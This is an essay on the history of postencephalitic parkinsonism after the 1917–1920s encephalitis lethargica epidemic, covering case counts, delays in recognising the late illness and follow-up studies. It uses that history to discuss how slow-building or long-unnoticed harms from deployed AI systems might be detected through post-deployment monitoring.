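# Postencephalitic parkinsonism and the surveillance of delayed harms from deployed AI systems

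## The disease, its late form, and what makes a harm slow to recognise

Encephalitis lethargica was an epidemic inflammation of the brain that spread across much of the world from about 1915 to the late 1920s. Constantin von Economo, a neurologist in Vienna, described it in 1917 and named it after his patients' heavy sleepiness. Its cause is still unknown. Many survivors later developed parkinsonism, a term for slowness, stiffness, loss of facial expression and sometimes tremor from any cause. Physicians call it postencephalitic parkinsonism when they attribute it to an earlier attack of encephalitis lethargica. It was the most serious lasting or delayed effect of the disease in adults.

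*Lethargic Encephalitis*, Main's study of Glasgow's 1923 epidemic, describes a police constable of 28 who had both the acute disease and its late form. His first illness lasted four months and brought neck pain, double vision, giddiness and lethargy, with intervals of delirium. Six weeks after leaving hospital he was back on duty. A year after the attack he was considered fully recovered, and he married a year later. More than four years after the attack, his left arm began to tremble. By the spring of 1928 his face had become stolid, he spoke in a hurried monotone and he bent forward as he walked.

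People who release AI systems, or who have to live with them, face a related problem. Some harms may take years to build up, while others may begin in the first week and be mistaken for something else. The question is how far medicine's experience with late illness can help people find these harms. The comparison covers only detection, since nothing in software corresponds to an inflamed brain.

### The acute illness and the late one

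Rogers, Mastellari and colleagues (2024), in *Encephalitis lethargica*, reviewed the case notes of 614 patients admitted to a London neurological hospital between 1918 and 1946. They report that the illness typically began with headache, fever and malaise, quickly followed by severely disturbed sleep that lasted several weeks. One patient fell asleep and woke ten weeks later. Another slept so deeply that a hot-water bottle blistered her skin.

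Von Economo sorted the cases into three forms, which *von Economo Encephalitis* (Dickman, 2001) describes largely in his own words. The most typical was the somnolent-ophthalmoplegic form, which combined sleepiness with weakness of the eye muscles. Patients fell asleep while sitting, standing or eating, sometimes with food still in their mouths. When roused, they were alert and fully oriented, but they soon slept again, and in severe cases the sleep deepened into coma and death. Patients with the hyperkinetic form had jerking and twitching movements, anxious restlessness and persistent insomnia. A large group of these cases appeared in Italy and then Austria in the winter of 1920. In the amyostatic-akinetic form, patients became rigid and slow without true paralysis. They seemed profoundly demented to a visitor, but von Economo found their minds intact. This form was the least common overall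 but dominated the chronic cases, for which von Economo reserved the word parkinsonism.

Rogers and colleagues found that the late illness often began with stiffness on one side or an arm that no longer swung. One man noticed that he was rowing in circles, and another patient had trouble playing the piano. Many later developed a fixed face and a quiet, flat voice. Some had oculogyric crises, attacks lasting a few minutes in which the eyes turned upwards and sideways and stayed there. The immobility could lift briefly, as when a man who usually held himself still caught another patient who was falling. Children more often changed in character than in movement, and Main put those with severe disorders of conduct in a separate group.

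Von Economo wrote that parkinsonism could directly follow the acute attack or appear four or five years after an apparently complete recovery. A mild first illness did not protect against it. Some patients could not recall a first illness at all. Physicians still dispute how long the interval between the acute illness and parkinsonism usually was.

Apart from the eye crises, few of these signs were unique to survivors of the epidemic. Critchley (1924), in *The Parkinsonian Syndrome*, compared 25 patients whose parkinsonism had followed lethargic encephalitis with 50 who had paralysis agitans, the ordinary disease of old age now called Parkinson's disease. Both groups had rigidity, weakness and tremor, with the same posture, gait and facial expression, though any one of these could be absent in either group. To tell which disease a patient had, a doctor therefore needed to know whether the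 patient had had lethargic encephalitis years before.

### Sixty-five thousand cases, or a million

French army doctors at Verdun saw cases in the winter of 1915–16, and von Economo's first patients fell ill a year later. By the winter of 1918–19 the disease was epidemic in Europe and had reached Russia and North America. It returned in the following years, mainly in winter, and its peak year varied by country. Sweden's worst year was 1921. England and Wales peaked in 1924, when doctors notified 5,039 cases and 1,704 people died. The acute disease faded after 1927.

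Physicians had by then reported about 65,000 cases worldwide, according to Mortimer (2009), in *Was encephalitis lethargica a post-influenzal or some other phenomenon?* Hoffman and Vilensky (2017), in *Encephalitis lethargica*, estimate that more than one million people were affected. These figures can both be right because the first counts only cases that a doctor diagnosed and reported, while the second includes unreported cases. If both are right, roughly one case in fifteen was reported.

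The tally probably missed many people. Encephalitis lethargica became notifiable, meaning that doctors had to report it by law, only at the start of 1919 in England and Wales and in July 1920 in Sweden. Many countries kept no statistics on it, according to Encephalitis International's *Encephalitis lethargica*. No laboratory test existed, so a mild case could easily be recorded as influenza or not recorded at all. In February 1921, two investigators from Sweden's national bacteriological laboratory searched four hamlets in the northern parish of Vilhelmina and identified 35 cases among 129 inhabitants, as Karlsson and Häggström Gunfridsson (2026) report in *Encephalitis lethargica in Sweden, 1920–1930*. The parish had fewer than 10,000 people but accounted for 187 of the 1,512 cases that Sweden reported that year. It may have been hit unusually hard, but Karlsson and Häggström Gunfridsson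 accept that the visit probably brought to light the kind of mild cases that other districts overlooked.

Doctors also reported some people who had other conditions. For 1925, London County Council (1925) listed 304 notified cases in London but only 250 "actual cases". In Glasgow, Main dropped five of the 70 people notified in 1923 after reviewing their diagnoses. Mortimer mentions the suspicion that the label became a catch-all that included such things as epidemic hiccups. These errors inflate the count, but on this evidence they look much too small to cancel the undercount.

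The figure of one million has little independent support. Hoffman and Vilensky take it from a 1982 paper by the epidemiologists Ravenholt and Foege, and Karlsson and Häggström Gunfridsson cite the same paper among their sources for about a million infections between 1917 and 1940. Brainin, Teuschl and Gelpi (2024), in *"Spanish flu," encephalitis lethargica, and COVID-19*, give two to three million. Mortimer thinks the true number can only be guessed at, which seems the fairest reading.

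The death rate is also uncertain. Von Economo estimated that 40% of patients died, 14% recovered completely, 26% recovered with some defect but could work, and 20% became chronic invalids. His figures cover clinically well-documented cases, which were probably the more serious ones. Karlsson and Häggström Gunfridsson report an average mortality of only 10–15%. Counting more mild cases lowers the death rate even though the number of deaths stays the same.

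### Latency, recognition delay and attribution

The word "late" is often used for three different ideas, which an invented case helps to separate. A furniture workshop starts using a new glue in 2000. In 2006 a worker notices numb fingertips. Other workers later notice the same, and their doctors blame cold weather or age. In 2014 one doctor realises that several of these patients share an employer, and by 2016 specialists generally accept that the glue damages nerves.

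Latency is the time between an exposure and the first sign of the harm it causes, here six years. Recognition delay is the time between the first cases of a harm and general acceptance that it exists and has a given source, here the ten years from 2006 to 2016. Attribution means deciding whether a particular exposure caused a particular harm. It can remain difficult even after 2016 because a worker with numb fingers may also have diabetes, another cause of numbness.

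The time a harm takes to appear and the time people take to recognise its cause can vary independently. If the glue had numbed fingers within a day, the workers might still have blamed the cold for ten years. If it had taken thirty years but turned the fingertips bright blue, the first doctor to see them might have asked about the glue immediately. With encephalitis lethargica, both intervals lasted years in some cases. According to Vilensky, Gilman and McCall's *A Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Encephalitis Lethargica and Postencephalitic Parkinsonism* (2010), von Economo was seeing parkinsonism in apparently recovered patients by 1920, and physicians generally accepted it as a sequela by about 1924.

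How long a harm takes to recognise depends a good deal on observability, meaning how far the exposure and the harm leave signs that someone can record. In postencephalitic parkinsonism the harm was plain to see, but the exposure was hidden. *Ocular Manifestations Following Encephalitis Lethargica* reports that often the only clue to when the disease had begun was a past "influenza" or "cold" with a brief spell of double vision. Vilensky and colleagues conclude that physicians in most cases diagnosed the acute attack only in hindsight, often from what the patient told them. That invites recall bias, the error that arises because people with a disorder remember past exposures differently from people without it. A patient who has searched his memory for a cause may recall a cold that a healthy person would probably have forgotten.

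The background rate is how often an outcome occurs without the exposure in question. A harm that adds to a common complaint can go unnoticed for a long time, whereas one that is otherwise rare stands out. Parkinson's disease is mostly an illness of later life, so chance could not easily explain so many young patients who moved like old people. Rogers and colleagues counted 614 encephalitis patients at a London hospital, with a median age of 29 on admission, against 294 patients with Parkinson's disease there over the same years.

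Cohort follow-up means tracing everyone in a defined group of exposed people over time, not only those who come forward. Glasgow had a list of patients to trace because the law had obliged doctors to report cases in 1923. A physician examined the patients a year later, and in the spring of 1928 Main accounted for all 70, examining every survivor but two and interviewing the relatives of those two. Of the eight people who had seemed fully recovered in 1924, five were still well, two had parkinsonism and one had developed a nervous illness after pregnancy. A survey that stopped after twelve months would have counted the constable as cured. Two other patients had recovered since 1924. Of the 65 whose diagnosis stood, 18 were dead by 1928, 18 had parkinsonism and only seven had recovered completely. These are small numbers from one city, and Main warned that the epidemic of 1923 differed in some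 respects from those of other years.

### Late harms from AI systems in use

A deployed AI system, such as a chat assistant or software that ranks job applications, is a trained model in real use, together with the product or procedure around it. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting information on the system's use, behaviour and effects after release. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that monitoring is needed because tests before release cannot fully predict what happens once a system interacts with people, other software and institutions.

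They want governments to gather information on which companies and sectors adopt a model, how people use the products built on it, and what effects and incidents follow. An incident report, which records one harmful or dangerous event linked to an AI system, belongs to the last category. Much of their argument is about linking these kinds of information. A complaint that hiring software rejected an applicant unfairly may point to a wider problem if half an industry uses that software than if a single firm does. In medical terms, adoption and use describe the exposure, while effects and incidents describe the outcome, and it is hard to attribute one to the other without data on both. The paper is a proposal supported by examples from other industries, such as drug safety and transport, so it cannot show how well such a scheme would work for AI.

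A deployed system can cause delayed harm by gradually changing its users or an institution. Suppose doctors in a hospital read scans with the help of an AI system that performs well. After some years, the older doctors are out of practice at reading scans unaided, and the younger ones have never learned. The system has no defect and nothing went wrong on any particular day, so nobody has an incident to report. To detect the loss, someone would have to test the doctors without the system and compare the results with those from before it arrived. Stein and colleagues name over-reliance in particular sectors as a risk that adoption data could help locate, although such data would show only where people rely on AI, not what they can still do without it.

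An unnoticed fault in the system differs from the doctors' loss of skill. Suppose that software for transcribing spoken prescriptions has, from the day of release, a fault that makes it confuse two drug names when the speaker has a certain accent. If such a speaker uses it in the first week, a patient may come to harm that week, but the hospital may take years to find out why. The latency is then short and the recognition delay long. If no such speaker uses the software, the fault remains but does no harm. An engineer can look for it in the software and in stored records of its use, without tracing any patients. Correcting the fault prevents further errors of that kind, whereas taking the scan reader away would not restore the doctors' skill.

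The two can also occur together. A pharmacist who has stopped checking the dictated text because it has been right for years is less likely to notice a wrong drug name.

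## 1917 to 1928: how physicians recognised and counted the late illness

When encephalitis lethargica appeared in England in the spring of 1918, doctors commonly said that anyone who survived the acute stage would recover completely. Tredgold, of the Bethlem Royal Hospital in London, had seen hundreds of patients by 1925, when he reported in *Some Observations on the Mental Changes occurring in Encephalitis/Lethargica* that experience had "completely shattered" this belief. He wrote that grave after-effects could set in months or even years after a patient seemed well.

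The early optimism is understandable, because in 1918 hardly anyone had survived the disease long enough to develop a late illness, and the acute stage killed so many people that physicians gave it most of their attention. Tredgold gives a death rate of 48.3% among 1,273 cases from 1919 and 1920.

The early optimism faded in the records of Arthur Hall, a physician at the Sheffield Royal Hospital who saw some of the first English cases. The historian McAllister traces his work on the after-effects in *Contextualising Long Covid* (2024). In 1922 Hall reviewed the hospital's patients and found that many had fully recovered, including an old lady who was "as well as she ever was". Others still had pain in the head or back. Over the next year his list of after-effects grew to include mental and respiratory disorders, changes in moral character, excitement at night and parkinsonism. Parkinsonism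 therefore joined the list four or five years after the first Sheffield cases.

Tredgold still gave parkinsonism little attention in 1925. He thought the mental after-effects more serious than the physical ones, and the change of character perhaps the most serious of all. His article has a great deal about children who stole, lied and started fires, but almost nothing about the stiff, slow young adults who were filling hospital clinics. He mentions "tremor and rigidity" only in passing and never uses the word parkinsonism.

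### Parkinsonism joins the list, 1920 to 1924

Vilensky, Gilman and McCall (2010) reviewed the medical literature of the epidemic years in *Does the historical literature on encephalitis lethargica support a simple (direct) relationship*. They concluded that parkinsonism was not at first part of the acute illness and was not typically the predominant chronic form. Oculogyric crises, which later doctors treated as a hallmark of postencephalitic parkinsonism, had no connection with it in the early reports. In their companion paper, Vilensky and colleagues say that physicians first recognised parkinsonism as a sequel in 1920, well after they had identified lasting movement disorders and mental disturbances.

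The decisive reports came from France. Von Economo (1931), in *Encephalitis lethargica, its sequelae and treatment*, credited Sicard and Paraf with first drawing definite attention to how often parkinsonism followed the disease. French doctors also named the condition parkinsonism because it looked like Parkinson's disease. In 1921 the neurologist Souques published a forty-page report on parkinsonian syndromes. Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, credit Souques more than any other neurologist with bringing together the varied manifestations of parkinsonism. Vilensky and colleagues recount that, once Souques accepted the link, he suggested that a woman who had had Parkinson's disease for twelve years had developed it from an attack of encephalitis lethargica in 1910, several years before anyone had described the epidemic.

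Gabrielle Lévy, a neurologist at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, devoted her 1922 thesis to the late manifestations of the disease, drawing on 129 patients. Karlsson and Häggström Gunfridsson report that 70 of them, or 54%, developed parkinsonism, some within days of falling ill and others months or years later. Lévy called parkinsonism the most frequent residual effect.

The mix of patients can explain why that differs from the finding that parkinsonism was not typically the main chronic form. The Salpêtrière was a centre for neurology, so people with disordered movement were likely to end up there. School doctors saw a different group. In 1924 London County Council reported on 193 children who had had the disease, of whom 89 showed changes in conduct and only five had parkinsonism. Neither figure measures how often parkinsonism followed encephalitis lethargica in the whole population.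 Doctors' ideas of the typical sequel must have depended heavily on where they worked.

Physicians were slower to recognise parkinsonism than other sequelae, partly because of when it appeared. When a child's character changed, it often did so during the illness or as soon as it ended, so a parent could date the change and connect it with the fever. Main found that the excitable, unstable children in the Glasgow series had all been restless from the time of their illness. An adult whose arm stiffened after two healthy years had no similar reason to connect it with the fever.

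Doctors could also attribute the symptoms to conditions other than Parkinson's disease. Before the stiffness became obvious, patients complained of exhaustion, slower thinking and a sense that everything was difficult. Von Economo warned that doctors often took these complaints for a functional illness, one without physical damage. The symptoms also fluctuated. One of Hall's patients could drive a three-ton lorry from Sheffield to London and back in three days, yet at other times had tremor, stiffness or paralysis. According to McAllister, doctors easily mistook such cases for neurasthenia, a common diagnosis of the time that meant nervous exhaustion. They could also suspect the patient of malingering, and Hall believed that some people were hoping for a pension.

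Meanwhile, the symptoms of the acute disease kept changing. The sleepiness and eye palsies of 1917 gave way in later waves to insomnia and jerking muscles. In its report for 1924, London County Council quotes a Newcastle doctor who no longer saw the old type that spring, but a painful, jerking form that was hard to tell from acute rheumatism or an abdominal emergency. Hall found it almost necessary "to create a new type for each case", and an Italian colleague distinguished thirteen forms. Physicians therefore had to decide what counted as an attack before they could link a late illness to an earlier one.

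Doctors also had few survivors to observe. Tredgold gives 538 notified cases in England and Wales in 1919 and 914 in 1920. If 48.3% of these patients died, about 750 known survivors were scattered across the country. Most family doctors would have had none, and hardly any would have had enough to notice a pattern. A large neurological hospital could gather dozens of them, which probably helps to explain why physicians in Paris noticed the pattern.

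By about 1924 physicians generally accepted parkinsonism as a sequel of the acute illness, although many patients could not describe an acute attack. Vilensky and colleagues note that in a British government report of 1922, 64 chronic patients had a history of the acute disease and 50 had none. Doctors usually assumed that patients without such a history had had an attack too mild to notice, but historians have since questioned this.

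The length of the recognition delay depends on the starting point. Physicians generally accepted the late illness in about 1924, seven years after von Economo described the acute disease in 1917 but only four years after the first reports of parkinsonism as a sequel in 1920. The seven-year figure is a poor measure of slowness because it includes time in which many of the late cases had yet to develop. The usual story that physicians were slow to recognise the late illness depends on that figure.

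Four years may underestimate the recognition delay, which runs from the first cases of a harm, and those may predate the first reported cases. Some of Lévy's patients had parkinsonism within days of falling ill. If that also happened in 1917 or 1918, doctors probably saw early cases and gave them another name, and the true delay would then be between four and seven years. It would be longer if Souques was right about the 1910 patient, but that diagnosis was made in hindsight.

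### The notification register

To find out how common the late illness was, physicians needed a list of people who had had the acute disease. In England and Wales, compulsory notification had provided one since January 1919. Doctors reported cases to the local medical officer of health, who was responsible for public health in a district. *Parliament and the Professions* (1921) records the Minister of Health's statement that medical officers had sent the Ministry special reports on practically all cases, and that the Ministry's own doctors had inquired further where this seemed necessary. The system recorded 1,572 cases and 495 known deaths in the year to March 1921.

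The Ministry drew on these reports for an analysis of more than 1,250 cases from 1919 and 1920, published in September 1922. Its main author was Allan Parsons, a medical officer at the Ministry. The newspaper article *Strange Malady* called the analysis the fullest report any nation had yet issued on the disease.

District medical officers could use the same notifications to follow up patients. One district's *Annual report for 1924 of the Medical Officer of Health* has a table listing each patient's date of notification, whether the patient died, how far the survivors had recovered and whether the officer regarded the case as genuine. The last column gives an update from the end of March 1925. A boy of seven, notified on 30 April 1924, was at first drowsy, nervous and easily startled at home. By the following March he was back at school after three weeks' convalescence at the seaside. The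 table also lists a girl of twelve who moved very stiffly and dribbled saliva. An officer with such a table could return to the same households each year, including those that had stopped seeing a doctor.

Notification was for tracking infections, and its use for late illness was largely a by-product. Its weaknesses show most clearly in London, where by the end of 1925 London County Council knew of some 800 people who had survived the acute illness. About half of them had never been notified by a doctor, so a follow-up that relied on the register alone would have missed them.

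Doctors had notified 111 of the 119 schoolchildren who fell ill in 1924, but only 25 of the 74 who had fallen ill in earlier years. Doctors may have become better at recognising the disease, particularly during the large epidemic of 1924. But the older cases had also reached the school doctors by a different route. Many of those children probably attracted attention because they were in trouble years later, and someone asked about an earlier illness only at that point. The register was therefore least complete for the early patients, who had lived long enough to show late effects.

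The notifications also included people who had never had the disease. London County Council analysed 222 of the 305 cases notified in 1925 and found that 45 patients had a different illness. It then counted 179 genuine cases, although subtracting 45 from 222 leaves 177. The published death rate of 45.3% fits 81 deaths among 179 patients, so the error is probably in the 222 or the 45. Either way, about a fifth of the notifications analysed were wrong.

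London County Council described some of these mistaken cases. A woman of 62 had three days of fever, pain in her back and arm, and ten days of drowsiness. The hospital diagnosed a mental disorder with delusions. A woman of 55 had a sudden fit, a squint and double vision, followed by insomnia and then drowsiness. Her doctors eventually put this down to hardened arteries and a haemorrhage in the brain. Both women had signs that any doctor watching for encephalitis lethargica might have reported.

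Official encouragement to look for the disease made mistaken diagnoses more likely. Before the epidemic of 1923, Glasgow's medical officer sent the city's doctors a memorandum on the signs of encephalitis. Main later suspected that many doctors had been too quick to report cases as a result, and doubted whether all seven patients who recovered completely had had the disease. If some had not, the Glasgow figures make the outlook for genuine cases look better than it was. Missing mild cases would have the opposite effect, because people who fell slightly ill and recovered were the least likely to be recorded.

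The council could repair some of the omissions. In February 1928 the county's medical officer sent a London borough the details of patients whom no doctor had notified, so that the borough could keep them under observation as it did notified patients. The borough arranged visits to the two who lived there. One had fallen ill in 1920 and, eight years later, spoke slowly but was quite intelligent.

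### Following the patients: Sheffield, Glasgow and the Ministry

Hall's study in Sheffield was an early attempt to measure the after-effects across a whole city. The Medical Research Council, which funded medical science for the government, published it in 1926. Hall wanted to know how many patients recovered, which after-effects were most common, whether the type of onset predicted them, and how much economic damage an epidemic did. He and his colleagues sent a questionnaire to doctors across the city and a second one a year later, and gathered information on 301 cases.

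Patients with a severe acute illness were more likely to develop lasting illness, and less likely to recover, than those with a mild attack. This pattern helped doctors advise families, but the way they applied it could make it misleading. McAllister explains that doctors could take a mild first attack as a reason to doubt that a later illness came from encephalitis, and to suspect hysteria, neurasthenia or dishonesty. Every patient dismissed for that reason would be missing from the count of mild attacks with bad outcomes, which would make the pattern look stronger than it was. The method was also limited because Hall's team relied on what each doctor knew about a patient and did not examine all 301 themselves.

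Hall himself kept meeting patients who were exceptions to the rule. After a mild attack they had become tired, shaky, stiff and apathetic, and many could not go on working. A cutler had lost the "sureness of eye and arm" that his trade required, and a musician's right hand could no longer keep pace with the left. Hall was particularly surprised that the condition was most common between 15 and 35. Men made up 72% of this group.

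The Glasgow series was much smaller but more thorough. Main sorted the patients into the same five groups at one year and at five years: complete recovery, incomplete recovery, disordered conduct, parkinsonism and death. She names the patients who changed groups, so readers can see which groups the late cases came from.

Main counted 18 patients with parkinsonism, including two who had since died. Ten of the 18 had been in other groups in 1924: two had seemed fully recovered, three had been nervous or sleepless, three mentally unstable, and two had shown disorders of conduct. More than half of the parkinsonism in the series therefore appeared after that first review. The 1924 count also included a girl whose stoop, staring eyes and mask-like face later disappeared, which led Main to doubt that she had ever had true parkinsonism.

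These movements between groups also matter for the Sheffield results. Hall sent out his second questionnaire only a year after the first. Some of his patients had been ill since 1918, so the study did include long intervals, but it could hardly show what would happen to people who fell ill in the great epidemic of 1924. If they followed the Glasgow pattern, many of those who were only nervous or tired in 1926 may have developed parkinsonism later.

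The Ministry of Health attempted something similar for the whole country in the *Report of an inquiry into the after-histories of persons attacked by encephalitis lethargica* (Parsons, 1928), which runs to more than 200 pages. McAllister quotes Ministry figures, very probably from this inquiry, for 3,558 patients notified between 1919 and 1926, of whom 1,464 had sequelae. The Ministry concluded that no other infectious disease caused so much subsequent ill-health and disablement in proportion to the number of people it attacked.

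Doctors had notified more than 9,000 cases by the end of 1924 alone, so the 3,558 were well under half of those on the register. The proportion found to have sequelae therefore depends heavily on which patients the inquiry reached. People in hospitals, asylums and special schools are easy to find, whereas those who have recovered tend to move house and forget about the illness, which would raise the proportion. Patients from 1924 and later had been ill only recently, which would lower it. The total does not show which effect was larger.

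Set side by side, the main counts of the 1920s differ so much that they might describe separate diseases.

| Source | People counted | How they came to be counted | Number with lasting or late effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| London County Council, report for 1925 | About 800 survivors | Known to the council, about half of them never notified | 137 (17%) |
| McAllister, quoting the Ministry | 3,558 notified patients, 1919–1926 | National inquiry | 1,464 (41%) |
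| Main | 65 genuine cases from 1923, including those who died | Nearly every survivor examined after five years | 40 (62%) |
| London County Council, report for 1924 | 193 children | Reports on children known to the school medical service | 151 (78%) |

Much of the spread comes from differences in how thoroughly investigators looked for after-effects and for how long. London's 137 were only the survivors "known to have suffered" some after-effect, and the council admitted that it did not know the full extent. In Glasgow, investigators visited almost everyone. The children at the bottom of the table are a special case because school doctors had little to report about a child who had recovered and behaved well. Main's figure is probably the most reliable for a single epidemic, but it rests on only 65 people and includes any lasting defect, from irritability to complete immobility.

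None of these counts was final. Doctors in England and Wales notified another 1,394 civilian cases in the 52 weeks to 3 November 1928, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates (*HC Deb 15 November 1928 vol 222 c1074*, 1928). The survivors among them entered the register in the year Parsons published his report.

### Clinics, schools and beds

Recognition changed how other people judged some patients. A man who began to steal or to hit his family after an unrecognised attack could go to prison, though Tredgold thought he was not responsible for these acts. London's juvenile courts dealt with many children who had begun pilfering after the disease. Even when a diagnosis gave the court a medical explanation, the magistrate had nowhere to send the child. Ordinary residential schools found that these children disrupted the others, partly because staff had to make allowances for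 their poor health.

The law made the problem worse. Under the Mental Deficiency Act, a person qualified for institutional care only if the defect had existed "from birth or from an early age", and some people took this to exclude a child who had developed normally until twelve. Tredgold argued that any age before about sixteen should count. He also thought it unwise to certify a child who might still improve, and some did improve slowly over several years. Meanwhile, these children had no suitable place to go. Between 200 and 300 schoolchildren in the London area had serious disturbances of intellect or conduct, and Tredgold called for a special establishment under medical supervision.

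Adults faced a similar gap. In 1924 the Board of Control, which oversaw mental hospitals, reported that 116 people with a history of encephalitis lethargica had entered them since the epidemic began. Tredgold suspected there were more, because he had seen signs of the disease at post-mortem in asylum patients whose doctors had never considered it. Most people with parkinsonism, however, were not legally insane, and convalescent homes turned away chronic cases. That left the Poor Law infirmaries, which mainly housed the elderly and destitute and which many patients wanted to avoid.

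Hall found a way round this in Sheffield. From 1922, workers there could pay a small share of their wages into a scheme that entitled them to treatment at the city's voluntary hospitals, which had previously depended largely on charity. In the mid-1920s Hall opened an outpatient clinic for encephalitis lethargica at one of these hospitals, where patients could return for years without occupying a bed or undergoing a means test. In Bristol, the illness could count as a form of poverty, because the special section for such patients belonged to a Poor Law institution. To be admitted, a patient had to satisfy an official that he was destitute and could not find work.

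McAllister goes further and argues that the diagnosis of postencephalitic parkinsonism took shape partly to fit such patients into the health system. This explains well why Hall stressed both permanent physical damage, which ruled out neurasthenia, and the hope of returning to work, which ruled out the Poor Law. It explains less well why doctors in Paris, who worked under other arrangements, had reached much the same category several years earlier. Hall also had clinical reasons for the diagnosis. He took the fixed stares, greasy faces and shaky movements he recorded as signs of lasting brain damage.

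Treatment could ease the illness without stopping it. Hall gave belladonna, a plant extract that doctors already used as a drug, to 19 patients at his clinic. Six did not benefit, three said they felt better, and ten improved to a degree Hall called astonishing. One young man who had needed help for months to wash, dress and eat became bright and alert. Hall had no untreated group for comparison and at first suspected that much of the improvement came from suggestion. He changed his mind after some patients raised their own doses against his advice and did surprisingly well. Even so, he saw no evidence that the drug affected the underlying damage.

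Special provision for patients grew slowly. The United States, England and Germany set up schools or behavioural programmes for affected children, as Karlsson and Häggström Gunfridsson note. By 1928 London was sending children to a dedicated unit at the Northern Hospital in Winchmore Hill. After negotiations with the Ministry and the hospital authority, London County Council also secured 50 places there for patients aged 16 and over, who were to arrive from May 1929. When it announced the places, the council wrote that the search for a cause and a cure was no closer to succeeding. It did not expect treatment to cure many of the new patients, but hoped to make them more comfortable and give their relatives a rest. London's doctors had notified about 1,900 cases since 1920.

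## 1930 to 2026: disputes over the length of the delay and the cause

By 1930 new cases of encephalitis lethargica had become uncommon, and for about six years physicians had accepted parkinsonism as one of its sequelae. They still disagreed about the usual delay between the acute illness and parkinsonism. Later researchers also questioned whether the acute illness had caused all the parkinsonism that doctors attributed to it. The second dispute affects the first, because a doctor who attributes parkinsonism to the wrong illness will measure the delay from the wrong date.

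### Four months or several years

Published estimates of the delay differ widely. *The Demise of Poskanzer and Schwab's Influenza Theory* (Estupinan, Nathoo and Okun, 2013) gives the usual delay as six months to a year after the acute episode. The medical humanities journal *Hektoen International* gives one to five years, with occasional cases as late as 45 years after the infection. *Late Progression of Post-Encephalitic Parkinson's Syndrome* (Calne and Lees, 1988) describes delays from none to several decades.

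Writers also often repeat that more than half of survivors developed parkinsonism within five years and 80% within ten. They usually name no study, so it is hard to tell which patients the figures cover. Taken literally, the claim does not fit the counts of the 1920s. In Glasgow, 18 of the 47 patients outside Main's group of deaths (38%) had parkinsonism after five years. The Ministry of Health found sequelae of any kind in only 41% of the patients it traced. Calne and Lees estimate that at least half of all survivors developed parkinsonism, but give no time limit.

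The percentages are easier to believe if they describe only the people who developed parkinsonism, half of them within five years and 80% within ten. Someone may have miscopied "half of the cases" as "half of the survivors", though this is a guess. If 40 of 100 survivors eventually develop parkinsonism, half of the cases is 20 people, while half of the survivors is 50.

Even the milder version implies much longer delays than those recorded in the case notes of the 614 patients Rogers and colleagues studied at the National Hospital in Queen Square, London. In the 511 cases with usable dates, parkinsonism began a median of 3.9 months after the first neurological or psychiatric symptoms. In 150 of them, or 29.4%, it began within seven days. The middle half of the delays spanned 18 months. Since more than a quarter of the patients developed parkinsonism within a week, roughly one in four must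 have developed it more than about a year and a half after the first symptoms.

Nearly 80% of the 614 patients had a continuous illness with no remission. The Glasgow constable's illness, which included years of apparent health, would have been unusual at Queen Square.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring the delay from different starting points. Suppose a woman has a week of fever in January 1920, feels well for three years and then notices that one arm has gone stiff. Measured from the fever, her delay is three years. The Queen Square method measures from the first neurological or psychiatric symptom, so if her doctor finds none before the stiff arm, her delay is zero. Some of the 150 patients with parkinsonism in the first week may have been like her. Others probably had von Economo's amyostatic-akinetic form, in which rigidity was part of the acute attack.

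The notes do not always distinguish these two groups. Patients reached Queen Square a median of three years after their symptoms began, and only 34 of the 614 arrived within 30 days. Rogers and colleagues treated any symptom missing from the notes as absent, and they accept that this may have hidden some features of the acute illness. If a patient had double vision for two days in 1920 and the notes taken in 1923 left it out, the onset would be dated too late and the delay would look too short.

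Because of how its patients were chosen, the study, like Lévy's series from the Salpêtrière, cannot show what share of survivors developed parkinsonism. The archive ends in 1946, so it excludes, for example, anyone who fell ill in 1924 and first became stiff in 1950. Doctors may also have been readier to connect parkinsonism with an illness two years earlier than with one twenty years earlier. Both the cutoff and this tendency would leave out some of the longest delays.

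Main's small series avoids several of these problems because doctors had reported her patients during or soon after the acute illness. More than half of the patients who developed parkinsonism did so after the one-year review, so the median delay in Glasgow was more than a year, far longer than at Queen Square. Main's follow-up stopped at five years and would have missed any later cases.

A few patients developed parkinsonism long after a clear first illness. Casals, Elizan and Yahr (1998), in *Postencephalitic parkinsonism*, describe a woman who had acute encephalitis in 1959, with sleepiness by day and insomnia at night, and recovered in six weeks. Ten years later, at 29, she developed weakness on her left side, slow movement and rigidity. Her doctors thought encephalitis lethargica was a plausible diagnosis, but she fell ill three decades after the epidemic and may have had another disease.

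Calne and Lees offer a possible explanation for such long intervals. The infection may have killed some of the cells in the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain that helps to control movement, and ageing may then have removed many of the rest. If so, a person could feel well for decades, with no active disease in the brain, until too few cells remained. Calne and Lees examined the last 11 patients at Highlands Hospital in Winchmore Hill, who had spent an average of 49 years in hospital. Ten had clearly deteriorated in old age. On a disability scale from 0 to 4, the group's average rose from 1.5 in 1979 to 3.3 in 1987. At 71, one man who had played cricket in the 1960s needed two nurses to help him stand.

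The evidence for this is weak. The 11 patients were all that remained of about 300 in the 1940s, and a retired hospital physician scored their 1979 condition from memory. The study also followed people who already had parkinsonism, so it can't show that the disease started late, only that it worsened late.

### Patients with no recorded attack

All these measurements depend on the patient having had encephalitis lethargica. In the second of their two 2010 papers, Vilensky and colleagues collected reports from 1922 onwards of doctors looking for the first illness and often failing to find it. The largest set came from Josephine Neal, who had supervised vaccine trials against the disease in the United States. In 1942 she sorted 507 chronic patients by their medical histories.

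| First illness in the patient's history | Patients | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encephalitis lethargica | 228 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Influenza | 104 | 20.5% | 65.5% |
| An illness that might have been encephalitis lethargica | 26 | 5.1% | 70.6% |
| No illness that resembled it | 149 | 29.4% | 100% |

On a strict reading, fewer than half of these patients had had encephalitis lethargica. If every case of influenza was a misdiagnosis of that disease, the share was about two-thirds. Neal thought the remaining patients might also have had an attack that nobody diagnosed.

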